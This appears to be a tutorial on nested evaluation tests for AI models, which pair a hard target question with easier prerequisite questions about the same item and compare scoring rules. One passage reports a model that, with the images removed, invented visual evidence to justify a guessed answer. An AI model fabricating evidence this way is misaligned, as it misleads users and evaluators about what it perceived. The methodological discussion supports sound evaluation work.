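# Nested evaluation tasks: testing whether a model can do the easier steps that a harder task presupposes

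## What a nested test is and what it guards against

Nested testing checks whether an AI model that answers a hard question correctly has the ability the question was written to measure. The tester also asks easier questions about the same picture, story or problem, chosen because anyone who can answer the hard question properly could answer them too. Psychologists have tested young children this way since the 1980s. They worried, as testers of AI models do now, that a right answer can come about in ways the tester never thought of.

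A picture shows seven identical boxes stacked in four columns that form a two-by-two square, viewed from above the front corner. The back column is three boxes high, the left column is two, and the right and front columns are one each. Six boxes show at least one face. The seventh, at the bottom of the back column, is completely hidden, but it must be there because two boxes rest on it. A person who counts these boxes and gets seven could also answer the simpler questions in this table.

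| Question about the picture | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How many columns are there? | 4 |
| How many layers are there? | 3 |
| How many boxes can you see? | 6 |
| How many visible boxes sit directly on a hidden one? | 1 |
| How many boxes are there in all? | 7 |

The questions follow those that *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) put to image-reading models. The paper's prompt defines a hidden object as one that has no visible face and is holding up something visible. Without the second condition, the total would have no single right answer, because more boxes could be standing out of sight behind the stack.

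The total is the *target task*, the hard task. The test should establish whether the model has the ability underlying it. The other questions are *prerequisite sub-tasks*, easier tasks on the same material that the tester assumes the target task presupposes. In a *nested test*, each level presupposes the levels below it for each item.

Suppose two models both answer seven. The first also reports six visible boxes, one of which sits on a hidden box. The second gets the hidden-box question right but reports only four visible boxes. That is a *violation*, an item on which the target answer is right and a prerequisite answer is wrong. Four visible boxes and one hidden box make five, so the second model's total does not follow from its own account of the picture. A *gate* is a rule that withholds credit, or stops the test, when the model fails a lower level. Under a gate, the second model gets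 no credit for answering seven.

The model may have reached seven through a *shortcut*, a way to get the right answer by using a cue in the test instead of the ability the tester cares about. If the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are a little above and a little below the truth, the right number tends to be the middle one, and a model can pick it without looking at any boxes. Rim and colleagues shifted their wrong options off centre for this reason, but they concede that the shift only weakens the cue. The model may also have guessed correctly by luck or made mistakes that cancel, such as wrongly counting five visible boxes and two hidden ones.

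### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by where the shapes were.

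At least three rules fit the original pictures: going by shape, going by position, or counting the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on any test picture made the same way, so correct answers need not show how the model reached them, however many such pictures the test includes.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that appeared on the scans, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

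Their main remedy is to change the data until the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, for example by moving the stars or adding data from a new hospital. In a nested test, the tester keeps the item unchanged and asks more questions about it. The tester therefore doesn't need to guess the shortcut beforehand, whereas they would move the stars only if they already suspected that the model was relying on position. But the tester does need to know what the target task presupposes, and telling a star from a moon presupposes little.

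### Morgan's canon

Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that learned to navigate a maze by smelling its paint. The rats had appeared to be distinguishing fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. This apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

Researchers who study animal minds have had a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon, since the 1890s. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan wrote that nobody should attribute an animal's activity to an advanced mental process when a more basic one explains it fairly well. Geirhos and colleagues offer a version for machine learning, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability for "that which can be adequately explained by shortcut learning". Others have applied the same preference to particular tests, as Kim, Sclar and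 colleagues (2023) did in *FANTOM* for questions they gave language models about characters' beliefs.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that most people now read the canon as a principle of parsimony, a preference for the simplest explanation, and that many philosophers think it hinders research. One problem is that "simplest" has several meanings, which can conflict. For example, crediting chimpanzees with human-like causal learning adds a mental process to the explanation, but it may require fewer evolutionary changes because chimpanzees and humans are closely related. Morgan himself denied that simplicity was a reliable sign that an explanation is true.

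The encyclopedia also describes another reading, on which the canon guards against seeing human traits that aren't there. On this reading, researchers have to rule out the basic mechanism before claiming the impressive one. A nested test requires only this check, and the tester doesn't have to believe that shortcuts are more probable than real ability. Morgan also allowed the higher explanation where there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher processes. Right answers about the visible and hidden boxes provide modest evidence of this kind, while the total alone provides none.

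### Control questions in the false-belief test

The older model for the method is the false-belief test, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983 to examine whether a child understands that another person can believe something untrue. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody moves it while he is away. The child then points to where the character will look for it when he comes back. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

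A wrong answer here might only mean that the child had forgotten where the object was at first. Wimmer and Perner checked for this. The 4- to 6-year-olds made many errors, but only about 20% of those errors came from children who also failed to remember the first location, so forgetting could not explain most of them.

In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave the test its best-known form. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and a doll called Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble (the belief question). The child must also say where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was in the beginning (the memory question), and must show beforehand that he or she knows which doll is which. Each child went through the story twice,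 and the second time the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing preschoolers. Every child correctly answered the control questions, which covered naming, reality and memory. On the belief question, 23 of the 27 preschoolers (85%) and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%) were right both times, while 16 of the 20 autistic children (80%) were wrong both times, pointing to where the marble really was. Because these 16 had passed the control questions, the researchers could conclude that they had followed and remembered the story but failed at judging the belief.

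The controls matter just as much when the belief answer is right. A child who never noticed Anne moving the marble will say that Sally will look in the basket, because the child thinks the marble is still there. The answer is correct, but the child reached it without thinking about Sally's mind. Experimenters require a correct answer to the reality question because it exposes this case. In *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) tested 85 four- and five-year-olds and gave no credit for a belief answer if the child had got a control question wrong.

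Control questions detect only failures in the steps they test, though. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task also requires the child to follow two characters through a story, grasp that Sally could not have seen the move, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she should. The reality and memory questions cover only part of this.

Some psychologists suspect that children can pass every control and still reach the right answer by a shortcut. A child might reason that Sally did not see the move, so she does not know where the marble is, so she will get it wrong. With two containers, the wrong one is the one where Sally left her marble, so the child answers correctly without representing any belief. Pesch and colleagues tried a story with three boxes. Dad puts Anna's chocolate in the blue box, moves it to the red box while she watches, and moves it to the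 white box after she leaves. Anna should look in the red box. Only 29% of the four-year-olds chose it, while 63% chose the blue box and 7% the white one, although the children had answered about 99% of the control questions correctly. In the two-box version, four-year-olds did well above chance.

Researchers disagree about what this result means. Another group found that children also did well with three boxes, and blamed earlier failures on confusing yes-or-no questions, but Pesch and colleagues asked an open question and still got low scores. The suspected shortcut does not fully explain the results either. A child who knows only that Anna will be wrong should pick red and blue about equally often, but these children picked blue more than twice as often as red. When the story was about the unexpected contents of a box instead of a hiding place, 44% of the four-year-olds gave the belief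 answer and only 13% chose the irrelevant object. The experiment therefore does not prove that four-year-olds use the shortcut, but it does show that nearly perfect control answers on the two-box test could not have ruled it out.

### Difficulty tiers, skill trees and nesting

People call several kinds of test "hierarchical", and most of them cannot detect a violation at all.

A *difficulty tier* is a set of separate questions grouped by how hard they are, where no question depends on a particular question in another tier. Pictures of five boxes could form an easy tier and pictures of thirty a hard one. If a model miscounts an easy picture and gets a hard one right, we can't conclude anything about the hard answer from the mistake, because the two pictures are unrelated. Requiring a pass on one tier before the next does not change this. In *The autistic child's theory of mind*, a follow-up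 to the 1985 study, only children who had passed at the lower level went on to a harder belief test. This determined which children took the harder test, but not whether a given answer on it rested on the easier steps it presupposes.

A skill tree is a list of abilities arranged from basic to composite, usually with a separate set of questions for each. Rim and colleagues cite as examples the benchmarks SpatialBench and SpatialTree, which sort spatial skills into five and four levels respectively, from observation up to planning, with different tasks at each level. A third benchmark, SpaCE-10, combines ten basic capabilities into eight composite tasks but reports the two levels separately. Readers can see how well a model does at each level, but not whether it got a particular composite task right and its parts wrong.

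Separate average accuracies don't determine how often violations occur, where a model gets the target right but the prerequisite wrong. Suppose that, on the same set of pictures, a model gets the target right on a share *p* and the prerequisite right on a share *q*. The share with a violation can then be anything from *p* − *q* (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*. If both accuracies are 60%, there could be no violations, or there could be violations on 40% of the pictures, which is two thirds of all the correct totals.

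A nested test pairs the answers to the easier and harder questions on each item. Only this pairing can show when a right answer to the harder question isn't backed by right answers to the easier ones. A nested test can also have more than two levels. In *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, the experimenters used the same story to ask children about the real state of affairs, then about one character's belief, and finally, "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look for the chocolate?"

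### What the inference rests on

The logic fits in two lines.

- If the target task needs the prerequisite, whoever can do the target on this item can do the prerequisite on it too.
- So a right target answer beside a wrong prerequisite answer calls for some other explanation.

The inference is only as sound as the claim that the harder step needs the easier one. The total of seven is the sum of the visible and hidden boxes, however they are counted, but a person can reach it without thinking about columns by counting the picture layer by layer, as four, two and one. If that person then miscounts the columns, the test records a violation even though the seven was properly counted. Rim and colleagues therefore treat the step from columns and layers to the visible count as a hypothesis about how counting usually goes, and they decline to call their whole breakdown a "proven causal prerequisite".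 A tester who treats a usual step as a necessary one will mark down models for counting in a different order.

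## Breaking the target task into the sub-tasks it presupposes

A tester can separate the necessary steps from the usual ones at a desk, before running any model. The procedure has five steps.

1. State the ability that the target task should establish, without mentioning the test.
2. List what anyone with that ability would have to know or perceive about this item.
3. Write one question for each entry on the list.
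4. Draw an arrow from each question to every question that depends on it.
5. For each arrow, try to find a solver who could skip the lower question and still answer the higher one properly.

Suppose a picture shows four equal blocks stacked from A at the bottom to D at the top, each a little to one side of the block beneath. The target question, whether the stack will stand or tip, tests the ability to judge from a picture whether a pile of objects will stay up. To answer it, the solver has to see which block rests on which and judge, at each of the three joints, whether everything above would stay on the block below. That gives three sub-questions, one each for A, B and C, of the form "If you glued together all the blocks above A, would that piece stay on A?" The stack stands if all three answers are yes and tips if any is no. A sub-question about the centre of mass would also test vocabulary,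 and a bricklayer who judges stacks well by eye could fail it because he may not know the term.

Testers easily neglect the fifth step. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, put five questions about stacks like this one to image-reading models:

- How many blocks are there?
- Is C's centre to the left of B's, to the right of it or directly above it?
- Which block sits furthest to the side of the block beneath it?
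- Does the stack stand or tip, and if it tips, at which joint?
- Would it stand without D?

They write that each question uses the result of the one before. But comparing C with B doesn't require counting the blocks, so it isn't surprising if a model miscounts them and still compares correctly.

The fourth question doesn't need the third either. For example, a stack might have three equal blocks, each one unit wide, with the second 0.35 units to the right of the first and the third 0.4 units to the right of the second. The third block has the largest offset, but it stays on the second because its centre is less than half a unit from the second block's centre. The combined centre of mass of the two upper blocks is 0.55 units to the right of the first block's centre, which is past the first block's edge, so the stack tips at the bottom joint.

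Across the whole benchmark, four of the sixteen models scored higher on the second question than on the first. That could not happen if every right answer to the second needed a right answer to the first. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, since "left, right or directly above" is easier to guess than a number.

The search in step five should cover only solvers who have the ability. Someone who answers "it stands" because most pictured stacks stand also skips every step, but the test is designed to detect that kind of guessing, so this case is not a reason to remove the arrow.

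One fault to watch for when a model writes the sub-questions is paraphrase. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that was asked to break down "What sport is being played?" and produced "What activity are the people doing?" and "What game is this?" A paraphrase doesn't test an easier step. Testers can detect one in the results because models get it right and wrong on almost exactly the same items as the target.

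The other fault is a question that helps but isn't necessary. *VCU-Bridge* (2025) has a model build each higher question from a lower question and its answer. A checking prompt then accepts the pair if the lower question is much simpler and helps with the higher one. Seeing a white coat helps a viewer work out that somebody is a doctor, but it isn't necessary, because the viewer could read the name badge instead. The dependencies between questions also need not form a single chain. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs in which one question can depend on several others.

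### Three grounds for a dependency

Some of the arrows left after step five are more secure than others. Rim and colleagues sort the arrows in their box-counting test by whether each arrow depends on arithmetic, on the wording of the task or on a hypothesis about counting. The same sorting works for other tests.

The claim that a task presupposes a sub-task is strongest when it rests on definition or arithmetic. If a model's total differs from the sum of its visible and hidden counts, at least one of the three answers must be wrong, however the model counts. This doesn't show that the model should have reached the total by adding.

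The sub-question also has to ask for exactly the quantity in the definition. Rim and colleagues ask how many visible boxes sit directly on a hidden one. If the two lowest boxes in a column are both hidden, the right answer is one, even though there are two hidden boxes, so a model that answered every question correctly would seem to contradict itself. Hidden boxes are stacked like this in 17.9% of the benchmark's views.

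The second ground is the wording of the question. "How many visible boxes directly support the top-most one?" presupposes that the solver has found the top-most box. If a model answers this correctly but picks out the wrong box as top-most, it did not answer the question as asked. It may have guessed, or two mistakes may have cancelled out. The tester can conclude that the right answer is unsupported, provided that the lower question shows which box the model treated as top-most when it answered the harder one.

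A numerical answer often doesn't show whether the model has found the right box. In the seven-box stack from the previous section, the top-most box is in the back column, and one visible box supports it. A model that mistakes the left column for the tallest will also answer "one". It will also correctly answer "How many boxes are in the top layer?", because the left column also has one box at the top. Asking the model to point to the box or colour it in would expose the mistake.

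A hypothesis about how people usually solve a task is the weakest reason to think that the task presupposes a sub-task. The step from columns and layers to the visible count rests on such a hypothesis. A violation here shows only that the model's answers don't follow the expected human pattern, so the tester should recheck the item but not withhold credit. Many such hypotheses come from the order in which children acquire abilities. Most children crawl before they walk, but walking doesn't require crawling, so this order is poor evidence about what a particular answer requires.

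### Two early hierarchies of physical reasoning

*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) is a two-level test for models that answer questions about videos. Its ten-second clips, made in a game engine, show balls, cubes and barriers. Level 1 has six tests, each with 128 videos, of whether the model can describe simple things it sees: shape, colour, direction of rolling, whether a ball is moving, the order of objects on a table, and which side of a barrier a ball is on. Level 2 has 16 tests of intuitive physics, each with 128 plausible and 128 implausible videos. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and reappear on the far side of a solid barrier, and the model has to say whether its path is plausible.

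The researchers tested seven versions of then-current video models. At level 1, they asked yes-or-no questions ("The ball on the table is red. Is this true?") and, for four of the six tests, also open questions. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven.

| Level 1 test | Yes-or-no questions (chance 50%) | Open questions | Chance on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 48–50% | 14–87% | 50% |
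| Colour | 50–52% | 70–93% | 25% |
| Direction | 46–50% | 11–27% | 25% |
| Side of the barrier | 48–50% | 0–50% | 50% |

At level 2, every model scored at or below chance (50%), while people averaged about 80%. Jassim and colleagues found the models' scores unsurprising because they regard level 1 as a requirement for level 2, and the models had already failed most of level 1.

That requirement is only partly convincing. A viewer can see a ball pass through a wall without knowing the word for its colour. Seeing which way the ball rolls and where it ends up matters much more, and those were the tests the models failed. The level 1 questions were also about different videos, so GRASP can't reveal a violation on any particular item. In a nested version, the model would answer questions about the same clip, saying which side of the barrier the ball started on, which side it finished on and whether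 the barrier had a gap before judging whether the path was plausible.

Weak perception probably did not fully explain the low scores either. When the researchers replaced the videos with written descriptions of the events, three versions of one model still scored only 50–54%, while GPT-4, a text model, scored 75%. One test of inertia also proved faulty, because people could not see that a ball had bounced off at the wrong angle. The researchers marked it so that others could leave it out.

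*Hi-Phy* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), an older benchmark, orders 15 physical capabilities into three levels. Its tasks are set in a copy of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Level 1 covers whether a hit will move an object, destroy it or leave it in place. Level 2 covers rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing, and level 3 covers nine more complex capabilities, including relative weight, timing and tool use. The researchers designed 65 task templates by hand, each meant to require one particular capability, and generated 100 tasks from each.

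A program trained by trial and error on one template at a time passed, on average, 37% of level 1 tasks, 20% of level 2 tasks and 15% of level 3 tasks after 5,000 attempts. After 30,000 attempts the figures were 67%, 66% and 52%, so levels 1 and 2 had become about equally easy for it. Twenty human players also failed more often, needed more attempts and thought for longer as the level rose. They played the levels in order, so practice should have made level 3 easier for them, though tiredness may have made it harder.

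These results are evidence that the tasks become more complex, as Xue and colleagues argue, but they don't show that anyone who can solve a level 3 task can solve the level 2 tasks beneath it. A program that fired at random, with no physical understanding, also saw its pass rate fall from 5.2% to 4.9% to 2.7%, so part of the rise in difficulty may come from there being fewer winning shots.

The benchmark also included a solver of the kind that step five looks for, a hard-coded program that picked a pig at random and shot straight at it without accounting for rolling or tools. It did better than the learning program, although it had five attempts at each task and the learning program had one. A tester can run a crude program like this on every level. If it passes a level, that task does not need the capability it is named after.

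### Writing a chain of four questions

Splitting a task into steps takes more care with stories than with blocks, because viewers can reach the same conclusion from different evidence. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) is a benchmark of 800 videos with four questions each. Some sets of four follow the steps a person might take towards a difficult conclusion. In the paper's example, a character fakes his death, and the model has to find the direct clues to the apparent death, notice a detail that doesn't fit, explain the purpose of the act and draw a conclusion. The benchmark gives credit only for answers that come before the first wrong one.

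Here is how such a chain might look for an invented film in which a man called Viktor goes out on a lake and does not return.

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct clue | What makes the villagers think that Viktor has drowned? | His empty boat drifts ashore with his jacket in it |
| Anomaly | What did Viktor load into the boat that is no longer there? | A second set of clothes |
| Purpose | How does the family's situation change after the boat turns up? | The insurance money pays off their debts |
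| Conclusion | What happened to Viktor on the lake? | He staged the accident and left |

No question reveals the answer to another. A more natural wording of the third, "Why did Viktor fake his death?", would reveal the conclusion. The second question is also needed because the fourth alone can't show that the model watched closely. In films, a character whose body nobody finds is often alive, so a model could reach the conclusion from that convention.

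Step five exposes a weakness in this chain. A viewer might miss the clothes but notice that Viktor's passport is gone from its drawer, or might recognise him in the last scene. Either viewer would reach the right conclusion from valid evidence but fail the second question. The writer can choose a film with only one anomaly and no later reveal, accept any valid anomaly as an answer, or treat the arrow as a hypothesis. The purpose question is weaker still, since a viewer can see that Viktor staged his death without knowing why.

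In *Video-MME-v2*, the accuracy of the five models examined fell steadily from the first question to the fourth in chained groups, but stayed roughly level in unchained groups. As with Angry Birds, this shows that the later questions in a chain are harder, but not whether answering them requires being able to answer the earlier ones.

### Separate prompts or one conversation

If the tester asks all the questions in one conversation, later questions can leak the answers to earlier ones. The last question about the leaning stack refers to "topmost block D". If the letters run upward from A, this reveals the answer to the first question, that there are four blocks. Jawaid and colleagues avoid the leak by asking each question in a new conversation with the picture attached. A tester who must use one conversation should ask the questions in order, show each only after the model has answered the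 previous one, and not let the model revise earlier answers.

The sub-questions also give the model information that helps it answer the target question. A question about boxes resting on hidden boxes reminds the model that some boxes are hidden, and once it has written down "six visible" and "one hidden", it only has to add. The total then shows what the model can do with help from the sub-questions.

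Asking sub-questions first can greatly change a model's accuracy on the target question. When Jassim and colleagues asked an open question about the video and let the model reply before asking the yes-or-no question, one model's score on colours rose from 50% to 80%. Sub-questions can also introduce errors. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, a model trained to ask itself sub-questions solved 14% of items that the original model had missed, but failed 8% that the original had got right. The tester can measure the effect by asking the target question alone and again after the sub-questions, and should report the two accuracy figures separately if they differ.

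When the sub-tasks are in separate prompts, the model may understand "layer" or "column" differently from one prompt to the next, so a violation may reflect only a change of meaning. Rim and colleagues repeat the same six definitions in every prompt that needs them. They also try all the questions on very easy cases first: a single object, two stacked objects and a two-by-two-by-two cube. If a capable model makes any mistake on these, they attribute the mistake to the prompt rather than the model.

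Random slips can also produce violations, where a model gets the target task right but the sub-task wrong. If a model has both abilities but slips independently on one in ten answers to each question, it will show a violation on 9% of items. Asking each question several times reveals these slips, because the wrong answers change from one attempt to the next. Hu and colleagues point out that answers to isolated sub-questions may not reflect what the model relies on when it does the full task.

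### Free answers, options and distractors

The format of a question can determine whether a model passes. In GRASP, one model named 93% of the colours correctly when asked open questions but scored at chance on the yes-or-no version. Some of the models answered yes to every yes-or-no question. A gate based on those questions would have stopped all seven models at colour, while one based on the open questions would have passed them. A tester can detect models that always answer yes by scoring true and false statements separately, since these models get every true statement right and every false one wrong.

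*The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) reports a similar result for models that classify pictures of birds at several levels, from broad groups down to species. It replaced each four-option question with four yes-or-no statements and accepted an answer only if the model said yes to exactly one. Accuracy fell by about 13% at the most specific level and by about 27% for getting every level right. Part of the drop comes from the stricter rule, since one extra yes makes the answer wrong. But the four-option format had also helped the model by showing which answers were possible.

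Free answers remove that help and make guessing harder, but somebody has to interpret them. Jassim and colleagues gave up on open questions about the order of objects because the replies were too hard to parse. One model scored 0% when asked which side of the barrier the ball was on, where random guessing would have scored 50%. A score far below chance usually means that the grader did not recognise the model's answers or that the model gave none.

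If the sub-tasks are multiple-choice questions, the tester has to account for lucky guesses across the whole chain. A model that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four yes-or-no questions all right, and a 1 in 4,096 chance if each question has eight options, as in *Video-MME-v2*. That benchmark also keeps the options similar in length, so that a model can't gain by picking the longest. At least one wrong option per question fits part of the evidence but contradicts a fine detail.

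Wrong options, or distractors, are most useful when each matches a specific mistake. For the question about columns, Rim and colleagues made pictures in which two columns share one colour, as if the solver had merged them. Models chose these pictures more often than chance, so the researchers could identify the kind of mistake the models were making. When humans answered wrongly, they showed no significant preference.

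Such distractors are hard to produce automatically. In a simple scene, two different mistakes can lead to the same picture, and one planned distractor always duplicated another. The researchers' program replaced duplicates with random colourings, which made up 22.4% of the picture distractors. A tester should count these replacements, because a model that picks one has not made the named mistake. Numerical options are no easier to produce. Even after the researchers shifted them off centre, the right total was the middle option in 28.7% of views, compared with the 20% expected if position gave no clue to the answer.

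### Running the test without the picture

Removing the picture or passage and asking the questions again shows which ones a model can answer without it. *MMGist* (2026) attributes such answers to clues in the wording or options, or to the model's existing knowledge of the world. Given only the text, models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge.

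The effect of a leak in a nested test depends on the level where it occurs. If the prerequisite leaks, the model passes it without seeing anything, and the test misses violations. If the target leaks, the model can pass it while failing the prerequisite, and these violations don't reflect its ability on a sound item. The tester therefore needs to measure leakage separately at each level.

A model that answers a visual question correctly once without the picture may have guessed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three, which suggests that most of the passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. However, the wording of some questions did give away the answer. One asked what process had made the "muddy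 channel" that "rescue workers" were clearing. The model said a flash flood, and invented torn-away banks and uprooted trees as the visible evidence.

Lucky guesses also distort summary figures. *MIRAGE* (2026) defines a "mirage-score" as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, and reports high scores on the main benchmarks. But a model that scores 50% on four-option questions with the images and 25% by guessing without them has a mirage-score of one half. Comparing the model's accuracy without images to chance avoids this problem.

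Removing other parts of a test item helps locate a leak. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares the full item with three reduced versions: the picture and options without the question, the question and options without the picture, and the options alone. If a model does well on the options alone, the leak is in the options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, also removes the question and keeps the picture. A model that still answers correctly has worked out what the tester wanted from the picture and the options.

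Even these runs can miss patterns that a model would learn from training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on the text of some of the test's questions, without the pictures, and testing it on the rest. On two benchmarks whose questions came from templates, this raised one model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points. Nested tests often use templates because a program can then compute the answer at every level. If most of the generated stacks have three layers, for example, a model can learn to answer "three" without using the picture.

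The simplest check for this requires no training. The tester calculates the score *b* that always giving the most common answer would earn, then converts a model's accuracy *a* to (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), so that zero means no better than that constant answer. All sixteen models tested by Jawaid and colleagues scored higher on the fifth question than on the fourth, which suggested that imagining a change to the scene was easier than judging the scene itself. But the constant answer was right far more often on the fifth question, and after the correction only three of the ten models accessed through online services still scored higher on the fifth.

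Rewriting a leaky question can introduce a new leak, so *Video-MME-v2* repeats the text-only run after every revision.

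## Scoring a group of nested questions

After a model has answered every question about an item, the tester turns the pattern of right and wrong answers into a score. Suppose there are four questions, as in the chain about Viktor's disappearance. Let *N* be the number the model gets right, and *L* the number it gets right before its first mistake. Testers mostly use one of four rules.

| Rule | Score for one group of four |
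|---|---|
| Average accuracy | *N*/4 |
| Squared share | (*N*/4)² |
| First-error truncation | *L*/4 |
| All-correct score | 1 if *N* = 4, otherwise 0 |

The score for the whole test is the average over all groups. Average accuracy scores each question separately. The other rules produce *group scores*, which depend on which combination of questions in a group the model answers correctly.

### What each rule rewards

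The table shows how the rules score some possible results on the Viktor chain.

| Clue | Anomaly | Purpose | Conclusion | Average | Squared | Truncation | All-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 75% | 56% | 75% | 0% |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 75% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 75% | 56% | 25% | 0% |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 25% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The squared rule ignores the order of the questions. It gives 56% to a model that answers the first three correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, and the same score to a model that misreads the drowning clue but gets everything else right. In a nested test, the first result is an ordinary failure at the hardest step, but the second is a violation because the model reached the right conclusion after getting an earlier step wrong. Truncation gives the first model 75% and the second 0%.

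Squaring the fraction of right answers in each group gives a model a higher average score when its right answers fall in the same group. With two groups of four questions, a model that gets two right in each group averages 25%, while a model that gets all four right in one group and none in the other averages 50%.

If the target is the last question in the chain, the all-correct score is the share of items on which the model gets both the target and every prerequisite right. It doesn't distinguish a model that failed one step from a model that failed all of them.

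Truncation is fair only if answering each later question requires answering the earlier ones. For example, a viewer who worked out Viktor's plan from the missing passport instead of the clothes would get only 25%.

### What a guesser and a competent model score

A scoring rule should give little credit for guessing and should not heavily penalize a competent model for an occasional mistake. How well each rule does this can be calculated from probability alone, assuming a model gets each question right with probability *p*, independently of the others.

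- Under the squared rule, its expected score is 0.25*p* + 0.75*p*². The average of *N*² is the variance of *N*, which is 4*p*(1 − *p*), plus the square of its mean, which is 16*p*². Dividing the sum by 16 gives the formula.
- Under truncation, it is (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴)/4, because the model earns the third quarter of the credit, for example, only by getting the first three questions right.
- Under the all-correct rule, it is *p*⁴.

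With eight options per question, a pure guesser has *p* = 12.5%. The competent model in the table has *p* = 90%.

| Rule | Guesser | Competent model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 12.5% | 90% |
| Squared share | 4.3% | 83% |
| Truncation | 3.6% | 77% |
| Truncation, with the run squared | 1.1% | 72% |
| All-correct | 0.02% (1 in 4,096) | 66% |

The guesser and the competent model both score lower with each row down the table. All-correct scoring removes almost all credit for guessing, but under it the competent model also gets no credit on a third of the items.

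This trade-off depends on how many questions are in the group.

| Questions in the group | Squared: guesser, competent | Truncation: guesser, competent | All-correct: guesser, competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0%, 85.5% | 7.0%, 85.5% | 1.6%, 81.0% |
| 4 | 4.3%, 83.3% | 3.6%, 77.4% | 0.02%, 65.6% |
| 8 | 2.9%, 82.1% | 1.8%, 64.1% | 1 in 16.8 million, 43.0% |

The squared score hardly changes, because it approaches *p*² as the group grows. The all-correct score keeps falling by a tenth with each new question. To stay above 80% on the all-correct score, a model needs to get 94.6% of questions right in groups of four and 97.2% in groups of eight. A guesser already has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting four eight-option questions all right, so further questions add almost no protection against guessing. A tester should therefore add a level only to match a step in the target task.

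Repeating the questions eases the trade-off. Suppose the competent model answers each question three times, and the tester counts the question as passed if at least two answers are right. If the model's slips are random, it passes 97.2% of questions, and its all-correct score rises from 66% to 89%. A model that guesses afresh each time passes only 4.3% of questions. Repetition doesn't help with mistakes that the model makes every time.

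Wrong answer keys have the same effect as slips, and no model can avoid them. In *RAVEN-Bench*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had independent reviewers check all 1,200 questions in their video benchmark, and the reviewers corrected 42 keys (3.5%). If those errors had remained and were randomly distributed, a flawless model would have been marked all-correct on about 87% of groups of four and 75% of groups of eight.

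The truncated score also depends on where the hard questions are. A model that gets the four questions right 98%, 94%, 88% and 80% of the time, again independently, has an average accuracy of 90%. Its truncated score is 84% if the questions run from easiest to hardest, but 70% if they run from hardest to easiest. The all-correct score is 65% in either order. A formatting error on the first question can also reduce the truncated score for the whole group to zero, since an unreadable answer usually counts as wrong.

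### Choosing a rule

The all-correct score suits a tester who wants to claim that a model can do the whole task on a given item, if the chain is short, the harder questions clearly presuppose the easier ones, and the answer keys are reliable. *FANTOM* uses this score for its questions about characters' beliefs. The score is less useful for comparing weak models, because most of them get close to zero.

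For longer chains, truncation gives partial credit, but not for unsupported conclusions. The squared rule is safer if an arrow is based only on a hypothesis about how people usually solve the task. It also suits unordered groups, in which the questions test several aspects of one ability.

Average accuracy is enough if the questions don't depend on each other. Testers should report average accuracy for each position in the chain beside any group score. Better still, they can publish how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurred. Four questions have only 16 possible patterns, and a reader can work out all four scores and the number of violations from those counts.

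Answers in the same group tend to be right or wrong together because they concern the same material, so the tester should estimate uncertainty with the group as the unit. To get a 95% interval, Hu, Gu and colleagues' scoring program draws whole groups at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval is wide when there are few groups. For example, an all-correct score of 20% on 100 groups has a standard error of four percentage points.

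### Video-MME-v2

The benchmark *Video-MME-v2*, released in April 2026, uses two scoring rules. Of its 800 groups of four questions, 519 are consistency groups and 281 are coherence groups, according to *GridProbe* (Eltahir, Ayash and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark to test a way of selecting video frames.

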